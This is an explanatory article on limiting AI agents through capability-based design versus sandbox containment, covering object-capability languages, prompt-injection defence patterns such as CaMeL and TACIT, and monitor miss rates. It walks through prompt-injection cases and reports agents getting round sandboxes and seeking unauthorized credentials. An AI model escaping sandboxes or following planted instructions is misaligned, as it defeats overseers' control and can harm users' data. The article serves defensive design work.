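# Removing capabilities by construction versus containing them in sandboxes for AI agents

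## What an AI agent can do, and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing again. Agents repair code, search the web, send email and operate other programs, sometimes for hours without supervision. The same abilities let them delete the wrong files or send private data to a stranger. Designers can try to prevent such harm in two broad ways. Removal by construction means building the agent so that it has no way to express or reach the dangerous action. Containment means letting the agent act freely inside a boundary meant to stop effects from leaving. The bounded environment is called a sandbox, and it can be a restricted process, a container or a virtual machine.

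Both ideas are much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes a glossary that defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access, and confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A language model is an awkward kind of borrowed program because nobody can inspect it and work out every request it will generate.

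### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a folder to work in and a time limit. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

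Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. On the second turn, the model requests the contents of the file and its tests. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in plain text, which ends the loop.

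The model itself never touches a file in that session. In the simple version that Simon Willison describes in his guide to coding agents, the model writes a line of text in an agreed format, and the harness finds that line and runs the matching function. Course slides from UT Austin likewise explain that nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool. *Agentao* (2026) presents a harness that developers can embed in other programs, in which the model proposes an action and the software determines whether and how it happens. A model can therefore affect the world only through what the harness carries out and what its words lead a human reader to do.

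An affordance is an action that the interface lets an agent request. Affordances vary widely in reach. A weather function returns a forecast, while a shell runs any program the machine permits, which is why Willison ranks tools that execute code as the most powerful. Some harnesses have the model write a short program instead of making single requests. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that one such program can combine several tools and the logic between them. The limits on the agent then depend on what the program can refer to by name.

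An agent's tools may also run in different places. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from external servers that the user has connected run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. An agent described as "sandboxed" may therefore have only its shell confined.

### Two meanings of "capability"

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) stress this combination in *Capability Myths Demolished*. A file path only names a file, since anyone can type the path and typing it doesn't grant permission to use the file. An open file handle, which the operating system issues to a program after a check, both identifies the file and lets the program use it. Miller and colleagues consider Unix's version of these handles nearly equivalent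 to the object capabilities that some programming languages and operating systems base their security on.

Writing about AI mostly uses "capability" to mean what a model can do, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does when it mentions the capabilities of an upcoming model. Odersky and colleagues use both this sense and the security sense in a single paper. "Ability" is the clearer word for what a model knows how to do, and it leaves "capability" free for the security sense. A model may have the ability to write a program that wipes a disk without holding a capability for any disk. Erasing that knowledge from the model, which researchers call unlearning, is different from limiting what an agent can reach.

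Most everyday software relies on ambient authority rather than capabilities. Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is the Unix function that opens a file. The calling program names the file but presents no credential, and the request succeeds only if the program already has permission. They compare this to doors without keys that open for anyone deemed worthy.

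Ambient authority matters for agents because it can give them access their tasks don't need. If a developer starts a coding agent on a laptop and gives it an unrestricted shell, every command the agent requests runs with the developer's permissions. The agent may then have access to private documents, saved passwords and the company's servers only because the developer does.

### What counts as removal, and what each limit rests on

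Removal by construction is a stricter standard than a list of approved tools. In Anthropic's agent software, a developer can put read-only tools on an "allowed" list, and the agent will run them without asking for permission. Tools left off the list stay available but require permission. A separate list blocks tools outright. When the harness denies a request, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach. Under removal by construction, the harness has no way to carry out the dangerous action, whatever the model requests, so nobody can approve it by mistake.

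One weakness of permission prompts is that users can approve actions by mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of prompts and pay less attention to them over time. Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model judge each risky request before it runs. In tests, this model blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The second sample is small, but its cases came from real sessions, and a miss rate of that order is a good reason to want limits that don't depend on judging requests one at a time.

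Containment lets an agent take dangerous actions but limits the damage they can do. For example, a command that deletes every file still succeeds, but the files are in a virtual machine that the developer can throw away.

Either kind of limit depends on a trusted base, which is all the code and settings that must be right for the limit to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the reliance is deserved. Odersky and colleagues are unusually explicit about theirs. Their system makes the agent write code in a restricted form of the language Scala, and its trusted parts are the compiler, the library that guards access to files and the network, the software that runs the checked code, and an optional local model for secret material. The trusted base excludes the model that drives the agent, all the code that model submits, and everything it reads, and they allow for the possibility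 that the model is working entirely for an attacker.

A flaw in the trusted base can allow a bypass, in which an effect that the design was supposed to exclude happens anyway. One kind of bypass is an escape, in which an effect crosses a sandbox boundary that should have stopped it. A bypass can also happen without a sandbox, for example when a file-reading function returns files it should refuse to return.

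Designers must weigh safety against expressivity, the range of useful tasks an agent can carry out through its interface. An agent with no tools is very safe, but it can't do useful work such as fixing tests. Odersky and colleagues treat this tradeoff as the central difficulty, since controls that are too strict block legitimate work and loose ones leave gaps.

### One task, two agents

One example for comparing the two approaches is a coding agent that must fix a failing test, where the fix needs a software package the project does not yet have.

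One designer builds a four-function agent that can read a file in one repository (the folder that holds the project and its history), edit a file there, run the project's tests, and add a package from a fixed list. Another designer builds a shell agent that gets a full command line in a virtual machine. The machine holds a copy of the repository, and its only network path leads to a package server.

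| What the agent can attempt | Four-function agent | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Any file in the repository | Any file in the virtual machine |
| Change or delete | Files in the repository, including the tests | Anything in the virtual machine, including its tools and settings |
| Run code | The project's tests | Any program it can write, find or install |
| Add packages | Those on the fixed list | Any that the server offers |
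| Send data out | No function for it | Requests to the package server |

The four-function agent is less expressive than the shell agent. If the package it needs is missing from the list, it is stuck until a person adds it. The shell agent can try five packages, compare them, write a throwaway script to isolate the fault, and search the project's history for the change that broke the test.

For the four-function agent's limits to hold, all of the following must work:

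- The harness must carry out those four functions and nothing else.
- The file functions must refuse every path that leads outside the repository, including a link that sits inside it and points elsewhere.
- The test run must have no more authority than the tests need.
- Every package on the list must be safe to install and run, and the function must accept no package from anywhere else.

The test run is the weak spot, because tests are code and this agent can edit them. If tests run with the developer's ambient authority, the agent can regain most of the capabilities the designer left out by editing a test and running it. Similarly, when the automatic mode in Anthropic's Claude Code starts, it drops any standing permission for package-manager "run" commands, because such permission effectively allows arbitrary code execution. It does let agents install packages declared in the project's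 manifest, which works much like the fixed list.

The shell agent's limits rest on different parts:

- The virtualization software must keep the machine apart from its host.
- The host must not share folders, devices or credentials that the task does not need.
- The network rules must block all egress, meaning traffic that leaves the sandbox, except to the package server.
- The package server must hand out packages and do nothing else on the agent's behalf.

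The shell, the test suite and the installed packages are all outside this trusted base, so the boundary should hold however they misbehave. The package server is inside it, which is easy to overlook because the server looks like ordinary infrastructure. OpenAI used a similar arrangement in practice. It ran its models' actions in isolated virtual computers, disabled internet access for some tasks, and let models install software through a package manager that it hosted internally. Models got round these controls in the summer of 2026.

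Both agents hand back a patch, and neither design limits what that patch does after a developer merges it.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions that somebody planted, it is overeager on the user's behalf, or it pursues a goal of its own. The last two imply quite different things about the model, but they pose much the same problem for limiting its actions, because in both cases the model pursues its task past its permissions. Counting them together leaves three sources of harm.

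The simplest way an agent does harm is by honest error. It misjudges what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for one that exists only for tests. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder entry that leads to another place on the disk, the same sort of link that the four-function agent's file functions have to catch. If a similar error happened in a virtual machine with no folders shared from the host, the developer would lose only the virtual machine's contents.

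Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. In the package example, the text might be in a package's documentation and tell the agent to send out any passwords it finds. Odersky and colleagues observe that coding agents often have access to a whole project folder, including secrets. They also observe that permission rules can miss the theft because the rules allow both the step where the agent reads the secret and the later step where it sends it. Their own system aims to prevent actions that the agent has no capability for, but planted text can still influence the model.

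The third source is a model that tries to get around limits to finish its task. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and looked for other credentials without asking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

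These sources test a limit in different ways. An honest mistake runs into it by accident. An attacker who plants an injection usually has to write it in advance, without seeing the particular setup. A persistent model can adjust after each refusal, so the limit has to withstand repeated attempts to get around it, which may expose any flaw in the trusted base. The four-function agent can make only a few kinds of request in those attempts, though a lot of code has to work correctly behind each one. The shell agent can examine everything within its reach with a full set of tools, and its designer is relying on a small number of barriers to hold.

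## Object-capability languages and the case for removal

Advocates of removal want programs to reach files and other resources only through capabilities, with no ambient authority. Code can then use a resource only if another part of the program has given it a reference. A component that never received a reference to a payroll file can't damage that file, however buggy or hostile the component is.

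*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) describes a restricted version of Java that follows this principle. Joe-E code starts with no privileges. In one example, the main program gives an image-decoding plugin an array of bytes and gets back a bitmap. According to the paper, the worst a malicious plugin should be able to do is return the wrong picture. It can't send network traffic, write to the disk or carry anything over from one image to the next. A reviewer can establish this from the plugin's interface, without reading its implementation.

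### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The standard argument for capabilities is a story from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he calls nearly true. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX, and customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

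SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a license to write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Every part of the system worked as its programmers intended. An access list, which records who may do what to each file, would not have helped. Lecture slides from UT Austin use a simplified version in which the compiler may write to the billing file but ordinary users may not. When a user names the billing file as the debugging file, the system checks whether the compiler may write to it, and the check correctly succeeds. The user chose the file, but the compiler supplied the permission. The compiler has authority from two sources, and its request doesn't specify which one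 it is using. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. A special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and files were not the only things that needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

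With capabilities, whoever installs the compiler gives it a reference to STAT. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a reference to the file that should receive it. The compiler writes to both files through these references, so it needs no file names. The customer's trick fails before the compiler starts, because the customer has no reference to BILL to give it.

A careless programmer could still write a compiler that mixes up its two references. Miller and colleagues concede that no security model prevents bad programs. They claim only that if a reference always carries its own permission, nobody can point a deputy at a resource they aren't allowed to use and rely on the deputy's permission to open it.

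An agent that falls for a prompt injection is in much the same position as the compiler, because it carries out a stranger's request using the user's authority. Capabilities would stop the stranger from directing the agent to a file it was never given, but not from getting it to misuse a reference it already holds for its task, such as one for sending email.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

The fullest statement of the model is the doctoral thesis of Mark Miller, a designer of the language E. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, treats a running program as a set of objects. Each object consists of some code and a collection of references to other objects. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold, and a message can itself contain references. An object B can then come to hold a reference to an object C in four ways:

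- **Initial conditions.** B already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- **Parenthood.** B creates C. At that moment no other object has a reference to C.
- **Endowment.** Another object, A, already holds a reference to C and creates B with that reference built in.
- **Introduction.** A holds references to both B and C, and sends B a message that contains the reference to C.

An object can also discard a reference or store it somewhere else, but neither gains it a new one.

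Under these rules, if a program consists of two groups of objects with no reference from either group to the other, the groups stay unconnected however long the program runs and whatever code it contains. Creating an object can't connect them, because the new object gets its references from its creator and only its creator has a reference to it, so it belongs to the creator's group. An introduction can't connect them either, because the introducer would need a reference into each group, which would mean the groups were already connected. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If a single object links the two groups, they can interact only as far as that object's code allows, so a reviewer knows which code to read.

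The pattern of references doesn't show everything an object can cause, though. Miller distinguishes permission, what an object can reach directly, from authority, every effect it can bring about, including through other objects. Suppose A can write to the password file and writes whatever text B sends it. B has no permission to change the password file, but it has the authority to do so. Looking only at direct references would miss this danger, while assuming that every object passes on everything it can would rule out many safe designs. Miller's solution is to study the behavior of the few objects in between and assume the worst about the rest. The same caution applies to the four-function agent's test run.

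### Granting a folder and taking it back

Attenuation means passing on a weaker version of a capability. The following pseudocode gives a helper program read-only access to one folder and later revokes that access.

```
function makeReadOnlyView(folder):
    enabled = true

    view = new object with
        list():      if not enabled, fail
                     return the names of the files in folder
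        read(name):  if not enabled, fail
                     return the text of folder.file(name)

    switch = new object with
        revoke():    enabled = false

    return view, switch

view, switch = makeReadOnlyView(reports)
helper.summarize(view)     # the helper now holds the view
switch.revoke()            # later calls through the view fail
```

The helper can't write or delete, because the view has no operation for either. It can't reach the underlying folder, because the language keeps an object's internal references private. It can pass the view to a third program, but that program loses access when the helper does. Miller calls this arrangement a caretaker and credits it to a 1974 design by Redell.

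Whether the example is safe depends on two details. First, `folder.file(name)` must reach only what is inside the folder. Java's ordinary file objects have a method that returns the folder above, and repeated calls reach the top of the disk. Sharing one such object would give access to every file, so Mettler and colleagues removed the method from Joe-E.

The second detail is that `read` returns text. If it returned a file object, the helper could keep that object after the revocation and perhaps write through it. Miller acknowledges this weakness in the simple caretaker. His remedy, the membrane, puts a similar wrapper around every reference that passes through it, and one switch disables all the wrappers. Neither pattern can take back text the helper has already read.

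### From the first capability systems to JavaScript

*Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) traces the term "capability" to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn on computers that run several programs at once. They defined a capability as the name of an object paired with a set of access rights. Some early systems, including the CAP computer at the University of Cambridge, built capabilities into the hardware. According to Mettler and colleagues, critics complained that the special hardware slowed these machines down and that managing capabilities separately made the machines more complicated. By 2010 nobody sold such hardware.

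The idea continued in operating systems such as KeyKOS, which Hardy's company, Key Logic, developed as the successor to a Tymshare system called GNOSIS. Hardy writes that the designers had feared capabilities would take up most of the machine's storage, but that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. EROS followed in the 1990s, and in 2000 Shapiro and Weber published a formal proof that its method of confining programs worked.

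Programming languages could apply the same rules to much smaller units than whole programs. Electric Communities created the first version of E to build a virtual world that ran across many users' computers. Miller and others turned it into a general language and used it to build CapDesk, a desktop on which an application receives only the files its user selects. Joe-E brought many of E's features to Java, and Caja did something similar for JavaScript so that web pages could safely include untrusted code. Hardened JavaScript continues this work by freezing the language's built-in objects, so that programs can't tamper with the ones they share, and by giving each program a separate global scope. Capsicum (an extension to Unix) and WebAssembly (a format for portable code) have brought parts of the approach to more widely used systems.

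### What E and Joe-E leave out

Ordinary object-oriented languages already come close to following the four rules. Making them comply fully means removing the features that give code a fifth way to obtain a reference or let it act without one.

An object-capability language must first remove forgeable references. A C++ program can turn a number into a pointer, so code can reach an object that nobody gave it. E has no such operation. Java doesn't either, but it lets programmers add "native" methods written in other languages. These methods can do anything, so Joe-E forbids programs from defining them.

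Mutable global variables are a less obvious problem, because one object can leave a reference in such a variable and another can pick it up, even if no reference ever connected the two objects. That would invalidate the proof that separate groups stay separate. E's rules exclude mutable global state. Joe-E keeps Java's global fields but requires that neither they nor anything reachable from them ever change.

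The standard library has to shrink as well. Java includes a constructor that takes any file name as text and returns an object that can read, write or delete the file. Code that can call this constructor can access any file on the disk without being given a reference to it. Miller calls the general fault a "magic name", a name that gives newly loaded code some authority the loading program didn't grant. The few names that E's loader does recognize carry no authority.

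Joe-E permits only those parts of the Java library that Mettler and colleagues checked one by one, a process they call taming. This work can be slow. For example, one constructor opens a named file inside a given folder, which seems to be proper attenuation, but if the caller supplies an empty value instead of the folder, the constructor treats the name as a full path and can open any file on the machine. Joe-E blocks this constructor and offers a substitute that checks for the empty value first.

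Joe-E also removes several features that seem to have little to do with security:

| Removed from Java | What it would let hostile code do |
|---|---|
| Reflection that ignores "private" markings | Pull hidden references out of an object |
| Exceptions that contain changeable objects | Receive a capability by accident when another component fails |
| Custom finalizers, which run when the system discards an object | Rescue and use an object that failed its own safety checks |
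| Catching serious errors, and `finally` blocks | Exhaust memory in the middle of an update, then exploit the half-changed object |

Joe-E's verifier accepts or rejects a program but never alters it, so every Joe-E program is also a Java program and works with the usual tools. Odersky and colleagues take the same general approach with the restricted Scala that their agents write.

Joe-E does not limit processor time or memory, so the malicious image plugin could run forever without returning a picture, which is worse than returning the wrong one. Preventing that requires a different kind of limit, such as the time and memory quotas a sandbox can impose.

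### Do the replies to the critics succeed?

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues dispute three common claims: that capabilities and access lists are equivalent, that capability systems can't confine a program, and that nobody can revoke a capability.

Miller and colleagues argue that the table behind the claim of equivalence is a snapshot and doesn't show how permissions change. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the permitted actions in the cells. An access list stores one column and a capability system stores one row, so the two seem to hold the same information. But an access list has to name everyone who may use the file, and it is hard to keep current if the names come and go. Access-list systems therefore give permissions to stable units such as user accounts, while capability systems can give each running program, or each object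 inside it, a different set.

This reply holds up, but part of it describes existing systems rather than what is possible. Miller and colleagues say that only one of the differences is impossible for an access list to match, which is that naming a resource in a capability system always brings the permission with it. Other differences hold for every system they know. Lampson, who devised the table, had suggested that its rows could stand for individual processes. An access-list system built this way could grant quite fine-grained permissions, but it would still be vulnerable to Hardy's confused deputy problem.

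The objection about confinement is that anyone who holds a capability can give it away. Boebert made the influential version of this argument in 1984, using a system with a low and a high level of secrecy, in which information may flow up but never down. The low program may write to a low memory segment, and the high program may only read from it. The low program stores its write capability for that segment in the segment itself. The high program reads the capability and can then write secrets where the low program will find them.

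Boebert's attack works only if a capability can travel wherever data can. KeyKOS, EROS and E separate the two, so a right to read data from a segment doesn't include a right to take capabilities out of it. The high program would find no capability it could use. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert is right about systems like the Amoeba operating system, where a capability is just a secret string of bits, unless the designers add further protection.

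Miller's thesis sets two more limits on the reply. The reply covers only open communication, not covert channels, such as a program signaling a secret by varying its response time. It also assumes that everyone relies on the same trusted platform. Between separate machines that share only a network, a program can send its secret keys to another program, which can then impersonate it, and Miller says that nothing can prevent this. The reply therefore shows that a capability system can control who gains access to what, but it does not settle the harder problem of whether a confined program can be kept from leaking a secret it knows.

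Critics also said that nobody can take back a capability once a program holds it. This is literally true, but Miller and colleagues answer that a forwarding object, like the one in the folder example, lets the helper keep its reference to the view while the view stops working. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), argue that the supposed proofs that capabilities can't support revocation or confinement went wrong because they examined only the arrangement of permissions. The helper has the same reference before and after the view stops working, so examining permissions alone doesn't show that the reference has become useless.

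On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter praised the paper but complained that it "cheats a bit" by extending the capability model to answer objections to it. The complaint is weak for revocation, because a forwarder is an ordinary program, and Miller argues that Dennis and Van Horn's original design already had everything a forwarder needs. His complaint is stronger for confinement, where the paper's reply splits the right to read into one right for data and another for capabilities. Miller and colleagues maintain that the result still fits Boebert's own definition of a capability machine, and nearly all real capability systems made the same distinction.

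Revocation still has practical drawbacks that an access list avoids. The person who grants access has to set up the forwarder beforehand, because a direct reference can't be revoked once it has been shared. The owner of an access list can remove a name at any time and can read the list to see who has access, whereas a record of who holds direct references to a file would leave out everyone who reaches it through a forwarder. Miller answers that access lists are similarly incomplete, because a user on the list can pass along requests for someone who isn't.

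A network failure can also prevent an order to revoke access from arriving, so access continues when it should have stopped. Miller proposes a forwarder that switches itself off when it loses contact with the grantor, which limits the delay to the length of a timeout.

### Why these systems stayed rare

USENIX Security rejected *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003. In *Notice of New Thread* (2003), Miller invited colleagues to discuss "our failure to convince". He and his co-authors believed that the myths had scared people away from capabilities. The myths may be part of the explanation, but the people who built these systems also report obstacles unrelated to misunderstanding.

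Existing software is the largest obstacle. Mettler and colleagues say that most existing Java code would fail Joe-E's checks, and that even code that passed often wouldn't be structured to benefit. They intended the language for new programs. A company can add Joe-E components to an older Java application, but the Java part keeps all its powers and stays in the trusted base. Hardy was more pessimistic about mixtures. He thought that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages, and that systems had to be built on capabilities. Few organizations will rebuild their systems that way to gain a security property that their users can't see.

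Libraries require continuing work. Mettler and colleagues call taming them, which means deciding which methods to permit, time-consuming and difficult. They consider it a substantial weakness of their approach because a single wrong decision can break the guarantees. Reviewers had already found unsafe methods on E's list of permitted methods. Joe-E's designers therefore approved only a small part of the Java library, although that library is much of the reason people use Java.

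A restricted language also depends on the language underneath it. Miller recounts that the J-Kernel, which added capabilities to Java by controlling how programs loaded their classes, stopped working when Java 1.2 changed the rules for loading system classes. Commercial pressure was another problem. Electric Communities refused to let users add their own code to its virtual world until it could do so securely, and the company failed before it could.

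Good explanations of capabilities were also hard to find. As late as 2017, the blog Habitat Chronicles complained that nearly all writing about them was very long, very old, or tied to a particular language or system.

Mettler and colleagues consider the need for training the greatest challenge in using Joe-E. They themselves had few problems with its restrictions. They converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines, and they describe a web server with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. But they had designed the language, so their experience is weak evidence of how an ordinary programming team would cope. For such teams, they suggest that one specialist design the interfaces between modules so that each module receives only the authority it needs. Programmers with less training can then write any module that the application's security doesn't depend on. Their code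 only has to pass the verifier, and if the verifier and the interfaces are sound, the limits on a module's authority hold even when its programmer is careless or hostile.

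## AI agents built without the dangerous powers

The division of labor that Mettler and colleagues suggest for Joe-E suits AI agents well. The model takes the place of the careless or hostile programmer, and a person decides beforehand what the model's requests or code can reach. Existing software is also less of an obstacle than it was for Joe-E, because a model writes new code for each task and can use whatever restricted language the harness accepts.

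### Narrow tools

The simplest way to remove a power is to offer only tools that lack it. A narrow tool performs one fixed action and takes a few arguments of stated types. Odersky and colleagues define a set of these for an agent that handles customer service at a simulated airline. One of them cancels a reservation:

```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

One function takes a reservation number as text and returns the reservation's record. The booking function accepts only three values for the cabin (business, economy and basic economy), so the agent can't use any other. No function runs arbitrary database commands, so the agent can't wipe the customer records, regardless of what a customer asks or what instructions someone plants.

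Types constrain an argument's form much better than its meaning. If a reservation number only has to be text, it can be the number of somebody else's reservation. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar weakness in a furniture shop's chatbot, which a user might persuade to return another customer's order. They suggest that the chatbot either ask for the customer's credentials before it acts or have access to only that customer's data for the whole session. The second remedy is a form of attenuation, because it gives the chatbot a weaker version of the order system in which other customers' order numbers don't match any order.

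Attackers can still manipulate an agent into misusing narrow tools. The four-function coding agent reads files from its repository, and text planted in one file could cause it to make a harmful edit to another. The strictest remedy that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe is the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the action's output. A chatbot built this way might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Text planted in the order database can't influence the model, because the model never reads the database. Designers can make the actions more flexible with templates, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

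### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubted in 2025 that general-purpose agents built on the language models of the time could offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do in exchange for protection.

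The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent see tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the assistant fixed both before opening the calendar. But it can still change the body of the email, which the assistant writes after reading the calendar.

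*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow integrity from data flow security. Control flow integrity means that untrusted data can't change which calls run, in what order or under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls, or the values that decide between branches of the plan. A fixed plan provides only control flow integrity. That may be tolerable when the plan is to send a schedule to a known colleague, but a plan to find and move files can still move the wrong files to the wrong place.

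One way to protect the arguments is to restrict the output of the model that reads untrusted text. In an example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. The agent starts a separate model for each file, and each model returns only a yes or a no. Another model then emails the files that got a yes. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent collect and send other files, because a yes or no can't contain an instruction.

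The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, handles richer answers. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing their contents. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, inserts the real value when it makes the tool call. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, including the steps that call a quarantined model.

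The sixth pattern, context minimization, deals with hostile text in the user's own request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and slips in an instruction to give a large discount. The chatbot first turns the request into a database query. The harness then deletes the request, including the instruction, from the model's context before the model writes the quote.

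Their comparison of designs for a desktop assistant shows the drawbacks of different degrees of restriction. The assistant has to handle requests such as finding all tax-related PDF files and moving them into one folder.

| Design | Usefulness | What text planted in a file can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full shell | Can in principle handle every request | Make the assistant run any command |
| Full shell, with the user confirming each command | The same, but the user must judge many obscure commands | Disguise a harmful command as a harmless one |
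| Fixed commands, results hidden from the model | Loses most of the model's skill at fuzzy searches | Nothing, since the model never reads the files |
| Commands chosen before reading | Works if later commands don't depend on earlier results | Turn the chosen commands on the wrong files |
| One isolated model per file, with restricted answers | Works if the task divides up by file | Get that one file misplaced |

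The last design offers the best compromise for this assistant, but only because sorting files is easy to divide into parts, which repairing code usually isn't. *Twin Agent* (2026) identifies the general limitation that a plan made before the agent reads untrusted data can't take account of what the data reveal, unless the system permits replanning or some restricted feedback. A coding agent often can't tell which file to edit until it has seen how the test fails. An email assistant is a much better candidate for planning in advance, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that its choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted messages.

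### CaMeL's planner, reader and interpreter

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on the arguments. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the flaw in his own dual LLM pattern that CaMeL addresses. In his example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes so that the privileged model never sees them, but text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. Every step then runs as planned, and the document goes to the attacker.

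CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan in a restricted version of Python. If the user asks for a reminder to Bob, whose address is in the latest email, the plan might look like this in simplified form:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Strangers can send email, so `message` is untrusted. `address` is untrusted too, because the reader derived it from `message`. Before the interpreter runs the last line, it applies a policy for sending email. The policy might be to send the email straight away if the address is in the user's known contacts, and otherwise to ask the user to approve it.

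The CaMeL paper calls these tags "capabilities", but they are labels that the interpreter checks, and holding one doesn't let a program use anything. CaMeL removes two dangers by construction, since planted text can't add a line to the program and the model that reads it has no tools to misuse. The check on the recipient is weaker because it is a rule that the interpreter applies when the program tries to send the email. If applying the rule means asking the user, it has the same weakness as other permission prompts.

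The CaMeL paper acknowledges this weakness and adds that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defense he has seen that doesn't add more AI, but he is wary of any system that needs users to think about security policies, which he still finds hard after two decades in application security.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. Agents in AgentDojo do jobs such as managing email and bank payments while the results of their tool calls contain planted instructions. Policies are easy to write for AgentDojo's tools because their arguments have clear meanings, such as the recipient in a function that sends email. Foerster and colleagues point out that a function that clicks on a screen position has no similar argument to write a rule about, because the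 effect of the click depends on what the screen shows.

Two related systems plan or check at different points than CaMeL does. As Foerster and colleagues describe Fides, its planner chooses one action at a time, and the system redacts each tool's output before the planner continues. Like CaMeL, it works poorly when untrusted data specify the actions to take, as in a request to carry out the to-do list in an email. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks every flow of data in a plan against its policy before the plan starts. An interpreter then runs the steps and can't add, remove or reorder any. Checking the whole plan first prevents a program from changing something in an early step and then failing a later check, which can happen in CaMeL because its interpreter checks each tool call as it comes.

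### TACIT: permissions in the types

In TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), the system by Odersky and colleagues, agents write a restricted form of Scala 3. TACIT also checks code before running it, but with the compiler of a general-purpose language instead of a special interpreter. The agent submits a short program, and if the compiler accepts it, TACIT runs it and returns the result to the model, which can then write another. The agent can therefore change its plan based on what it learns, which CaMeL's planner can't do.

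These programs can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library. Existing agents such as Claude Code can use TACIT as an additional tool without modification, but adding it does not remove any of the agent's existing capabilities, such as its ordinary shell. The project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, therefore recommends disabling the agent's built-in tools for running commands, handling files and fetching web pages.

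#### What the types record

A type normally describes the form of a value, such as text or a whole number. Scala's capture checking, an experimental feature of the language, also records which capabilities a value can use. Suppose `f` is a capability for a file. A function that takes some text and writes it to that file has this type:

```
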